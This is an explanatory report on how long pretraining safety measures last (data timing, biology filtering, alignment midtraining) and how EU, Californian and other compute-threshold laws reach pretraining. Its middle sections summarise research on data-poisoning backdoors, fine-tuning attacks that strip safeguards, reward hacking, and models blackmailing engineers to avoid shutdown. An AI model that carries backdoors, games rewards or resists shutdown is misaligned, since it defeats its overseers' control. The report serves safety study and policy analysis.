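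This is good evidence that the timing of training data affects how well its effects last, regardless of the amount, at least in very small models. The data covered music, chemistry and general instructions, and the researchers measured prediction error rather than whether a model refuses harmful requests, so the result isn't evidence about safety. A broader set of experiments, including some with models of 1 billion parameters, also favoured early exposure, but the version that held the amount of data fixed used only music followed by chemistry.

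### Keeping knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent models from acquiring dangerous knowledge, rather than training them to withhold it. They removed documents about areas of biology relevant to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mid-training data.

They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original test, whereas guessing among four options should score 25%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a second format in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others.

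Their filter has two stages. A text search first flags every document that contains at least two of 6,178 technical terms, which a Llama model had extracted from papers on the sensitive topics. This flagged about 8% of the pretraining documents. A small classifier then selects which of the flagged documents to remove. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes everything the search flags.

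Filtering was cheap. The full two-stage pipeline took 2.6 × 10^20 operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10^22 operations used to train one model. About half of that went on generating synthetic examples for the classifier. Using the classifier only on the mid-training data reduced the share to 0.61%. (The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D would give about 2.3 × 10^22 for training. The actual figure is higher mainly because the team's software repeated some calculations to save memory.)

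O'Brien and colleagues also varied how strict the filter was at each stage of training. The biology scores below are averages of the two test formats, and the general scores are averages of four ordinary benchmarks.

| Filter in pretraining | Filter in mid-training | Sensitive biology | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 39.7% | 56.1% |
| Strict | Strict | 29.9% | 55.5% |
| Strict | Two-stage | 30.4% | 57.9% |
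| Two-stage | Two-stage | 30.5% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Strict | 31.0% | 56.2% |

All four combinations brought the biology score most of the way down to chance, and they differed by only about a point. General ability hardly changed. But every filtered model had its data filtered at both stages, so the comparison doesn't show whether filtering the mid-training data alone would have worked. The answer would be useful to a developer who already has a base model, because the mid-training data was only a tenth the size of the pretraining data.

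The team mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes harmful text. Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. When the team then fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' biology scores did not change.

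In the harder test, the researchers acted as attackers and fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of papers like those the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the models with only post-training safeguards.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. It used roughly 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training, so its compute was far below the threshold in EU guidance, which treats someone who modifies a model as a new provider once they use one-third of the original training compute. Anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run many thousands. The researchers expect suitable data to be harder to get than chips, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would take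 more expertise to put together.

A filtered model can also use dangerous information it never learned if someone supplies it. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of sensitive biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, so the two safeguards complement each other. However, no model withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. This weakness may matter less when users have to find the right paper themselves, since they could then read it without a model's help. A company that keeps its model's parameters private could also make use of the weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of the removed material.

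These results seem to conflict with those of Maini and colleagues, whose filtered model complied with more harmful requests than one trained on raw web text. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project and found that filtering didn't consistently help those models resist fine-tuning either. They suggest that the results differ because the filters removed different kinds of content. A technical fact appears in few documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't easily reconstruct it. Complying with a harmful request or writing something toxic requires no precise knowledge, so a model can pick up the tendency from almost any text. They present this as speculation, but it explains both sets of results better than a general rule for or against filtering.

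### Harmful documents that outlast post-training

If a model can learn a fact from a few documents, it may also learn unwanted behaviour from a few. Researchers study this as data poisoning, in which an attacker places documents in the training data to cause such behaviour. Often the behaviour is a backdoor, which appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive post-training. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on data containing poisoned documents, then applied instruction tuning and preference training. The documents were designed to make the model do one of four things: produce gibberish, reveal the text of its prompt, favour certain beliefs or comply with harmful requests. With 0.1% of the pretraining data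 poisoned, the first three effects were still measurable after post-training. The gibberish attack persisted even at 0.001%. The attack meant to make models comply with harmful requests did not persist, possibly because safety training targets refusals most directly.

Zhang and colleagues expressed their results as shares of the data, and left open how model size affects vulnerability. Souly and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attacker needs a roughly constant number of documents rather than a fixed share of the data, so larger training runs are not harder to poison. About 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Neither the concentration of poisoned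 documents within a batch nor the proportion of batches containing them made much difference.

The largest of these models had about 22 times the parameters of the smallest and 20 times the data, so by the usual estimate it took more than 400 times as much compute to train. The extra compute did not protect it from the attack. Success depended on the absolute number of poisoned documents, not on their share of the data or the size of the training run.

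It's uncertain whether this holds in much larger models. If it did, the poisoned documents would add almost nothing to a compute figure. In a run of 16.7 trillion tokens, 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each would account for about 1/67,000,000 of the operations.

This result may not generalise far. The backdoor produced a simple fault, and more complicated behaviour may take more examples. The experiment also mainly measured how many documents it takes to plant a fault during pretraining, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured what remained after post-training. A fault planted with 250 documents may not survive a large company's full post-training.

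It is also unclear whether 250 good documents could have an equally large effect. Little else in the training data conflicts with a response to a rare trigger, but millions of documents show people acting against a general habit such as honesty. Planting a narrow fault therefore probably takes fewer documents than instilling a broad virtue.

Text without any trigger can have lasting effects too. In 2025, Anthropic trained models on synthetic documents about reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing it properly. Some documents described a fictional setting that encouraged this behaviour, and others described the opposite. The models' reward hacking rose or fell accordingly, and the change often persisted through further post-training.

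But the effects of even a large amount of text may not last. Tice and colleagues spread documents about misaligned AI throughout training, and these did no lasting harm after post-training. The benefit of their documents about aligned AI survived benign fine-tuning, but it did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

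### More pretraining can make a model more fragile

*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer et al., 2025) found that longer pretraining can make a model less capable after fine-tuning. After instruction tuning, a version of OLMo-1B pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2% worse on several standard benchmarks than a version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, despite using about 30% more compute.

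They call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to the parameters becoming more sensitive to change as pretraining continues. Any later change, even a random one, then does more damage to what the model has learned. Their theory predicts the worst damage when the fine-tuning task differs greatly from pretraining, in which case limiting the size of the changes may not prevent it. They also expect the problem to grow as developers train small models for longer. OLMo-1B had been trained on thousands of tokens per parameter, the upper end of current commercial practice.

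This can be true alongside Ji and colleagues' finding that more pretraining data strengthens the pull back to pretraining behaviour. Ji and colleagues studied which behaviour a model returns to when fine-tuning wears off, while Springer and colleagues studied how much capability it loses when its parameters change. Neither result shows whether a longer run makes a safeguard learned in pretraining sturdier or weaker. Springer and colleagues did not test refusals, so applying their finding to safety is a guess, though a reasonable one to test.

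### Does anything survive reinforcement learning?

Most experiments so far have used short fine-tuning runs or simple post-training. Leading companies now also use long runs of reinforcement learning, especially to teach models to reason through problems and to act as agents that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps. The few tests from 2026 have produced conflicting results on whether the effects of earlier data last through these longer runs.

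Alignment midtraining means adding documents about good AI behaviour during mid-training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) applied Tice and colleagues' approach to the company's own models. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) found that the effects of alignment midtraining tended to disappear during reasoning post-training, and that the method brought no clear improvement on more realistic chat and agent tests.

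Anthropic reached a more hopeful result two months later in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers were trying to correct behaviour such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down, which models from several companies had shown in fictional test scenarios. Baines and colleagues report that training on documents about Anthropic's constitution, its written principles for its Claude models, improved behaviour in agent tests unlike the training examples. The improvement could last through later reinforcement learning.

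The two companies used different models, documents and training methods, so it's hard to say which difference explains the disagreement. Baines and colleagues therefore designed a test and published its details. The test builds on a finding by Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were first trained on documents describing different principles.

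Baines and colleagues invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading ships. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules that never mention cost, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. The team trained existing base models on one set or the other, then gave them basic instruction tuning. Next, they fine-tuned each model on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit lead to the same choice, and tested it on cases where the two conflict.

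With these ambiguous examples, the earlier documents decided the outcome. A version of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens about it. Another version, trained on the same amount about profit, chose profit 92% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the ambiguous examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first version, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. The earlier documents contained more than 2,000 times as many tokens as the conflicting examples, which the paper puts at 45,000 tokens in one place and 80,000 in another.

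This is evidence against any theory in which the larger dataset always has the stronger effect. Ordinary pretraining may already favour low cost, which could explain why one model dropped the charter and reverted to earlier behaviour, but not why the profit-trained model also changed sharply in the other direction. The conflicting examples came last and showed the exact task in the test, and these advantages seem to have outweighed a much larger amount of earlier text.

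The effect of the documents also depended on the later training method. In a separate experiment with a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model, charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points over a control model after supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the gain was 8 points. In a version that reasoned before answering, the gain was moderate at first and shrank slightly over 256 steps of reinforcement learning.

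The models' knowledge of the charter lasted better than its influence on their behaviour. The charter-trained Gemma model sometimes quoted phrases in its written reasoning that it could only have learned from the documents, but still chose the cheaper crew. One of the two GLM models trained on the charter followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%, but both endorsed it at about the same rate in ordinary conversation, so a developer who only asked the models about their principles would have missed the change.

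These runs were small compared with a leading company's reinforcement learning, and most conditions were run only once. The setting is also artificial, and Baines and colleagues expect companies to have better methods than the public ones they used. So their results are better evidence that the effects of late documents can be fragile than that they always will be.

In all three tests, the documents were added after most of pretraining. No public test appears to track the effects of refusals, rephrased text or filtering from the start of pretraining through reinforcement learning at the scale leading companies use. The effects of filtering might last longer than those of the other two, since rewards for correct answers can't directly supply facts missing from the training data. But O'Brien and colleagues did not give their filtered models even ordinary instruction tuning, and a model that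 learns to use a search tool during reinforcement learning could retrieve the missing facts.

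## Which laws use training compute, and do their duties start early enough to affect pretraining?

Some safety measures, such as the biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues tested, are possible only before or during pretraining. A law can encourage them only if its duties apply by then. The EU, California, New York and South Korea all use training compute to decide which developers have safety duties. The EU expects developers to notify it about a large model before pretraining starts, but most duties in these laws apply to models that are finished or close to release.

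### The laws and their thresholds

The table includes a US order that is no longer in force, because its threshold worked differently from the others.

| Law | Compute threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^23 FLOP as a guide to which models count as general-purpose; above 10^25, a presumption of systemic risk | Duties apply since 2 August 2025; the Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
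| California SB 53 | More than 10^26, with extra duties for companies whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10^26, plus other conditions | In force since 22 January 2026, with no fines for at least the first year |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |

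The lower EU figure helps decide whether the rules for general-purpose AI models apply. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The figure is only indicative, so an unusually versatile model trained with less compute could still count as general-purpose, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech does not.

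The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider then has the additional duties that apply to systemic-risk models, but can contest the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria such as its number of users and the size or quality of its training data.

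California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a frontier model. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York amended its RAISE Act to follow much the same design as SB 53, but gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually gives them 15 days. South Korea's government set the threshold of 10^26 by decree, not in the Act itself, and added other conditions, so exceeding the threshold does not by itself bring a model under the safety duties.

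President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 set a compute threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, than for other models. None of the other four laws varies its compute threshold by the content of the training data. The order could do so because it singled out one recognisable type of data. A similar rule for ordinary language models would be harder to write, since a few dangerous papers can be mixed in with trillions of tokens of harmless text.

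Federal law could also override the two state laws, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal SB 53 or the RAISE Act on its own. That would take federal legislation or a successful court challenge.

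### What developers must do about training

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists three main duties for all providers of general-purpose AI models: technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. Documentation is the most relevant to safety work in pretraining. An annex to the AI Act requires providers to describe the training process and its main design choices, where the data came from, and how they curated it, such as by cleaning and filtering.

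The provider must show this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The documentation isn't public, but companies that build products on the model receive a shorter version. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk.

The public summary is much less detailed. It covers data from every stage of training, but the Commission designed it mainly to help copyright holders and others find out whether a provider used their material. Providers name their main sources, give the amount of data in broad ranges, and describe how they removed illegal content. The biology papers that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out are legal to publish and read, so a provider could leave a filter like theirs out of that description.

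Compliance has been patchy. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office sent formal requests in August 2026 to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined informal talks with the office.

Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate their models, protect them against theft and other attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents. The Brussels Times article *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the main risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Act does not prescribe a method for reducing these risks.

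The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice* explains that any provider of a general-purpose model can use the chapters on transparency and copyright, while the safety and security chapter is only for providers of systemic-risk models. Companies that sign the safety and security chapter write a Safety and Security Framework describing how they assess and reduce risks across their models, and they send the AI Office a report on each model.

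The safety chapter's first example of a suitable mitigation is filtering and cleaning training data, including data that might give the model undesirable tendencies. Others are training the model to refuse certain requests, screening its inputs and outputs, and releasing it to a few users at a time. A company can choose among these or use something else.

The Code also requires mitigations to be robust enough against attacks such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning, given how the company releases the model. This requirement may encourage data filtering more than the list of examples does. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, filtering resisted fine-tuning far longer than post-training safeguards did. That resistance matters most if anyone can download the model's parameters. If the company keeps them private, it can more easily argue that refusals and output filters are enough.

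The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories to the general-purpose AI (GPAI) Code must also assign four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Signatories must give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and compute. A company could use this arrangement to give a safety manager a veto over the pretraining data, but the Code does not specifically require one.

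The Code has a weaker legal status than a harmonised standard, which is a technical standard that companies can follow to be presumed compliant with the Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission had not yet asked the European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. So for now, no EU standard sets out how to filter pretraining data or test whether the filter worked.

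SB 53 is less specific about training. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, applies mitigations based on the results, and reviews the tests and mitigations before it releases a model or uses one extensively inside the company. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with certain weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

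None of this requires the developer to describe its training data. One exception in the definition may even weaken the case for filtering that data. The law excludes risks from information a model outputs if people can get it elsewhere in a substantially similar form, and many of the papers a biology filter removes are freely available. But a model that combines many of these papers into expert advice might still give users something they could not easily find.

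South Korea's Act requires companies to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's lifecycle. They must also have a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. "Lifecycle" is broad enough to include pretraining, but the Act has no specific rule on safety data.

None of the four laws requires a developer to report when safety data entered training. The EU comes closest, because the Code's standard documentation form asks for the main stages of training and, in a separate question, the data curation methods. A provider could answer both questions fully without revealing whether refusals entered at 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining, the start times that Sam and colleagues compared.

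Another California law, AB 2013, does require developers to disclose dates, though it has no compute threshold. It applies to developers of generative AI systems offered to the public in the state. Since January 2026, they have had to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including the dates they first used the datasets and whether they cleaned or modified them. But they don't have to identify which data were meant to improve safety or say when pretraining began and ended, so outsiders can't use the dates to work out how early in pretraining a safety intervention started.

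### When the duties begin

Among the laws now in force, the EU's has the earliest duties. The Commission expects developers to estimate a model's cumulative training compute, the EU's term for its wider total, before the large pretraining run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. In the notice, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it calculated it. The provider need not mention the data unless it wants to contest the presumption of systemic risk.

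The Commission also treats a model's lifecycle as starting with the large pretraining run, and expects the provider of a systemic-risk model to assess and reduce risks continuously throughout it. Together, these rules may allow the AI Office to ask about pretraining data while the provider can still change the data.

The schedule allows a company to finish its Safety and Security Framework after pretraining has begun. The Code gives signatories up to four weeks after notification to finalise it. A company that made its estimate the day before pretraining, and used all the time allowed, could finish its framework six weeks into the run. For comparison, the main pretraining run of Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter model took about six and a half weeks. Most companies plan further ahead than that, and a framework covers all of a company's systemic-risk models, so late frameworks are mainly a problem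 for companies training their first such model.

It is also unclear when the duty to reduce risks legally begins. The presumption applies once training compute "is greater than" 10^25 FLOP, and according to the guidelines the systemic-risk duties start when the model meets that condition. That happens 10% of the way through a run planned at 10^26 FLOP and halfway through one planned at 2 × 10^25. On a strict reading, the provider has to notify the Commission before pretraining but has no duty to reduce systemic risk until training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's broad view of the lifecycle suggests instead that the provider should consider risks from the start of pretraining.

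A provider could argue that it has no duties until release, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. That argument is hard to reconcile with the notification rule, which lawmakers wrote assuming that providers know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

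Early notice helps only if the AI Office uses it. Its first formal requests for information give some indication of its priorities. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August 2026 and reports that providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about their extra duties. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August and says the safety questions covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. Most of these topics concern a finished model, which is understandable because the office was in its first month of enforcement and dealing with models that companies had already trained.

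The office's stronger powers also apply late in a model's development. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A test just before release can reveal that a model has too much knowledge of dangerous biology, but filtering the training data at that point would mean repeating pretraining. The threat of a blocked release could still encourage a careful provider to filter the data before pretraining.

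SB 53 appears to apply just as early, since its definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has "initiated the training of" a frontier model and intends to use enough compute. A company can therefore come under the law on the first day of pretraining, though few of its duties are due then.

| SB 53 duty | Who has it | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large frontier developers | No date tied to a training run; the company must review it at least once a year |
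| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |

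Of California's duties, only the safety framework requirement is likely to affect pretraining. The state does not require a company to give notice before starting a large training run. But a company that already has frontier models must have a framework in place when it starts the next one, and must follow what it has published. The company decides whether to promise in its framework to filter pretraining data. If it makes that promise and breaks it, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

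South Korea's threshold depends on the compute a developer has already used, so its duties could begin during pretraining, but only once the total reaches 10^26. Executive Order 14110 would have applied earliest, because it required companies to report planned as well as current training of models above its thresholds. Companies had to report how they protected the training process against attack and the results of safety tests. They did not have to describe the content or order of the data, so an early reporting duty does not guarantee that regulators learn anything about safety data.

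### A model that crosses the threshold late

Early notification works only when the provider can foresee that a model will cross the threshold. Suppose a company plans to train a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, almost all for pretraining. After releasing the model in the EU, it decides to improve the model's reasoning with a further 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning. Its duties under the EU rules change as follows.

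| Step | Cumulative training compute | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Before pretraining | 8 × 10^24 planned | Estimate the total and monitor it; no need to notify the Commission |
| First release | 8 × 10^24 | Meet the ordinary duties for a general-purpose AI model |
| Decision to add reinforcement learning | 8 × 10^24, with 1.05 × 10^25 now expected | Notify the Commission within two weeks |
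| 80% through reinforcement learning | 10^25 | Take on the systemic-risk duties |
| End of reinforcement learning | 1.05 × 10^25 | Continue to assess and reduce systemic risks |

The amount of reinforcement learning is plausible. It would make up about 24% of the total, while DeepSeek spent about 20% of its budget for R1 on post-training. The provider also hasn't broken any rule, provided that its first estimate was honest. It should have included any later training it already planned, so the problem arises only when plans change. Since the Commission treats all of this as one model with one lifecycle, the provider can't avoid the threshold by calling the improved version a new model. (Different rules apply if another company does the reinforcement learning.)

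By the time the systemic-risk duties apply, pretraining is over. The provider can describe the data it used, because the ordinary duties already required it to document that data. But to filter the data, it would have to pretrain again, using about another 8 × 10^24 FLOP. That would cost about $5.6 million at Heim and Koessler's optimistic price and cause weeks of delay. The law does not explicitly require pretraining again, and a provider would probably try cheaper measures first.

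One such measure is to add safety data after pretraining but before reinforcement learning begins. There may be time to do this, because the two-week notification period starts once the provider knows the model will cross the threshold. Tice and colleagues substantially changed their models' choices by adding 500 million tokens of synthetic text late in training. Training a 90-billion-parameter model on that much text takes less than 3 × 10^20 FLOP, under 1/25,000 of the original compute. However, Baines and colleagues found that the effects of documents added late in training can shrink as training continues, so the provider would need to test the model again after reinforcement learning.

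The provider could also screen the model's outputs, limit who can use it or train it to refuse dangerous requests. These measures might be adequate for a model that stays on the provider's servers. They would do much less if the provider had released the parameters for download before deciding on the reinforcement learning. People would already have copies with all the knowledge the model gained in pretraining, and no duty imposed later could change those copies.

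The same model would remain far below California's threshold. A comparable case there would be a model planned at 8 × 10^25 operations that later reaches 1.05 × 10^26 through reinforcement learning, which SB 53 includes in its count. A company with no earlier frontier models would become a frontier developer when it began the reinforcement learning intending to cross the threshold. It would not have to notify the state, and its first duty tied to this model would normally be to publish a transparency report when it released the improved version.

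Such cases will become more common if companies spend a growing share of their training compute after pretraining. A lower threshold for notification alone, such as 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would cover the model in the EU example before pretraining starts. It would also cover many models that never reach 10^25 FLOP, while the current political pressure in the EU is to cover fewer models.

### The dispute over the EU threshold

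The AI Act lets the Commission change the threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary law, without reopening the whole Act. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators to keep up with better algorithms or more efficient hardware. To prepare for such decisions, its Joint Research Centre (JRC) convened a pool of experts between September 2024 and June 2025. JRC (2025) describes the six resulting reports, including one on compute thresholds and others on how to categorise models.

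In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September 2025 and preferred to keep the issue separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

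According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among that year's priorities and work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. It was unclear whether this meant postponing the criteria beyond 2026. If it did, the Commission would be reconsidering the threshold before developing other ways of identifying risky models.

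Two months later the Commission still hadn't committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote that the threshold was based on 2023 technology and expected tens of models to cross it in the following months. Amendments to the EU AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026, mostly to delay its rules for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that they did not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

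How much a higher threshold would help depends on how quickly training runs grow. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts how many models would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028. They first projected that the world's total AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They then estimated how much of it developers would use to train models they release, and divided that amount among large and small models in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023.

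| Threshold | Public models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

By this forecast, raising the EU threshold tenfold would roughly halve the number of models above it at the end of 2028. The reduction would be temporary because the largest training runs keep growing. Kumar and Manning cite estimates that the compute used for leading models grows four- to fivefold each year, which means tenfold growth in about a year and a half. Even with the higher threshold, the median forecast for the end of 2028 is more than twice the number of models that exceeded the current threshold in April 2025.

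The number of models in the forecast may differ from the number the EU will regulate. The forecast includes models that companies may never offer in the EU, and some image and video generators that might not count as general-purpose. It excludes companies that become responsible for a model by modifying it, and it misses many smaller models because its database covers only notable ones. *Article 52* requires the European Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, so the public should eventually be able to compare the forecast with the number the law covers.

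Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that moves with the largest training run. In their median forecast, a law covering every model trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest run to date would capture 14 to 16 new models each year from 2025 to 2028. Such a threshold would fit the AI Act's definition of high-impact capabilities, which compares a model with the most advanced ones and so changes over time.

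A moving threshold would make early notification harder, though. Before pretraining, a company knows how much compute it plans to use but often doesn't know how much its competitors are using, because many keep that secret. The regulator would have to publish the threshold, perhaps once a year, so that companies could tell before starting a run whether the duties would apply.

By 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", taking account of new technology, research and international standards. The legislature would have to pass any changes, whereas in the EU the Commission can make them itself. The department could recommend a definition that depends on more than training compute. But the required review covers only which models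 and companies fall under the law, not when their duties begin or what they must disclose about training.

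## How do the counting rules treat safety work?

Developers use compute to generate refusals, run filters and train a model on the results. This work brings the model closer to a legal threshold only if the law counts that compute. An annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines sets out what to count in much more detail than the definition in California's SB 53.

### What the EU counts

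The EU counts compute in two ways. To check a model against the indicative line of 10^23 FLOP, a provider adds up only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 threshold, the provider uses cumulative training compute, which also includes other work that makes the model more capable. *EU AI Act News* (2026), written by the law firm Mayer Brown after the July amendments to the Act, still gives 10^23 as the indicative line.

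The wider count comes from recital 111 of the AI Act. Recitals are explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law that help courts interpret its articles but don't create duties of their own. Recital 111 includes in the total activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission turned this into a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commission gives examples instead of a complete list because training methods change quickly.

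| What the compute is used for | In the cumulative count? | Example from safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | Training on refusals or rephrased text |
| Generating synthetic data that stays private | Yes, including discarded samples | Writing ten refusals and keeping the best one |
| Training weights that the developer merges or starts from | Yes | Averaging a model with a copy tuned to refuse |
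| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | No | Rephrasing web pages and releasing them for download |
| Purely diagnostic tests | No | Measuring the attack success rate |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it | No | Small trial runs to choose a start time |
| Training the parent model in distillation | No | Training a safe model for a smaller one to imitate |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No | Training a model to score answers for harmlessness |

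The rule on synthetic data counts the compute used to generate all samples, including those the developer discards. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it apart from other public text.

Erben and colleagues, the experts who advised the Commission's research centre, wanted a narrower rule. They would leave out the compute used to generate most synthetic data, public or private, because a developer can store the data and train other models on it, as with any dataset. They also point out that this compute is hard to trace. UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, drew on 17 models, many from companies that don't disclose their compute. They would count the compute for generated data only when the data's value depends on the current state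 of the model in training.

AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, while training on that move took about 10^11, so a count limited to parameter updates would have missed more than 99% of the compute. Language models also generate their own answers during reinforcement learning. Those answers are normally private, so under the Commission's rule the compute used to generate them should count, whether the model is rewarded for correct mathematics or for refusing a dangerous request.

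Neither of the Commission's lists includes running a safety filter. The biology filter that O'Brien and colleagues built does not update the model's parameters or generate any of its training text. A filter that selects well-written pages contributes to capability and so probably counts under the general rule, but one that removes virology papers is meant to reduce capability. Whether their filter counts would hardly matter, since it used less than 1% as much compute as training. The Commission also lets providers leave out calculations that software repeats to save memory, and doing so would reduce their training total by much more than the filter would add.

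The Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore honestly report 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that took 1.28 × 10^25. The margin is meant for real uncertainty, and providers must document their assumptions, so they can't use it to leave out safety training they know about. But most of the safety work described so far uses far less than 30% of a training run's compute, so its effect on the total is smaller than the allowed error.

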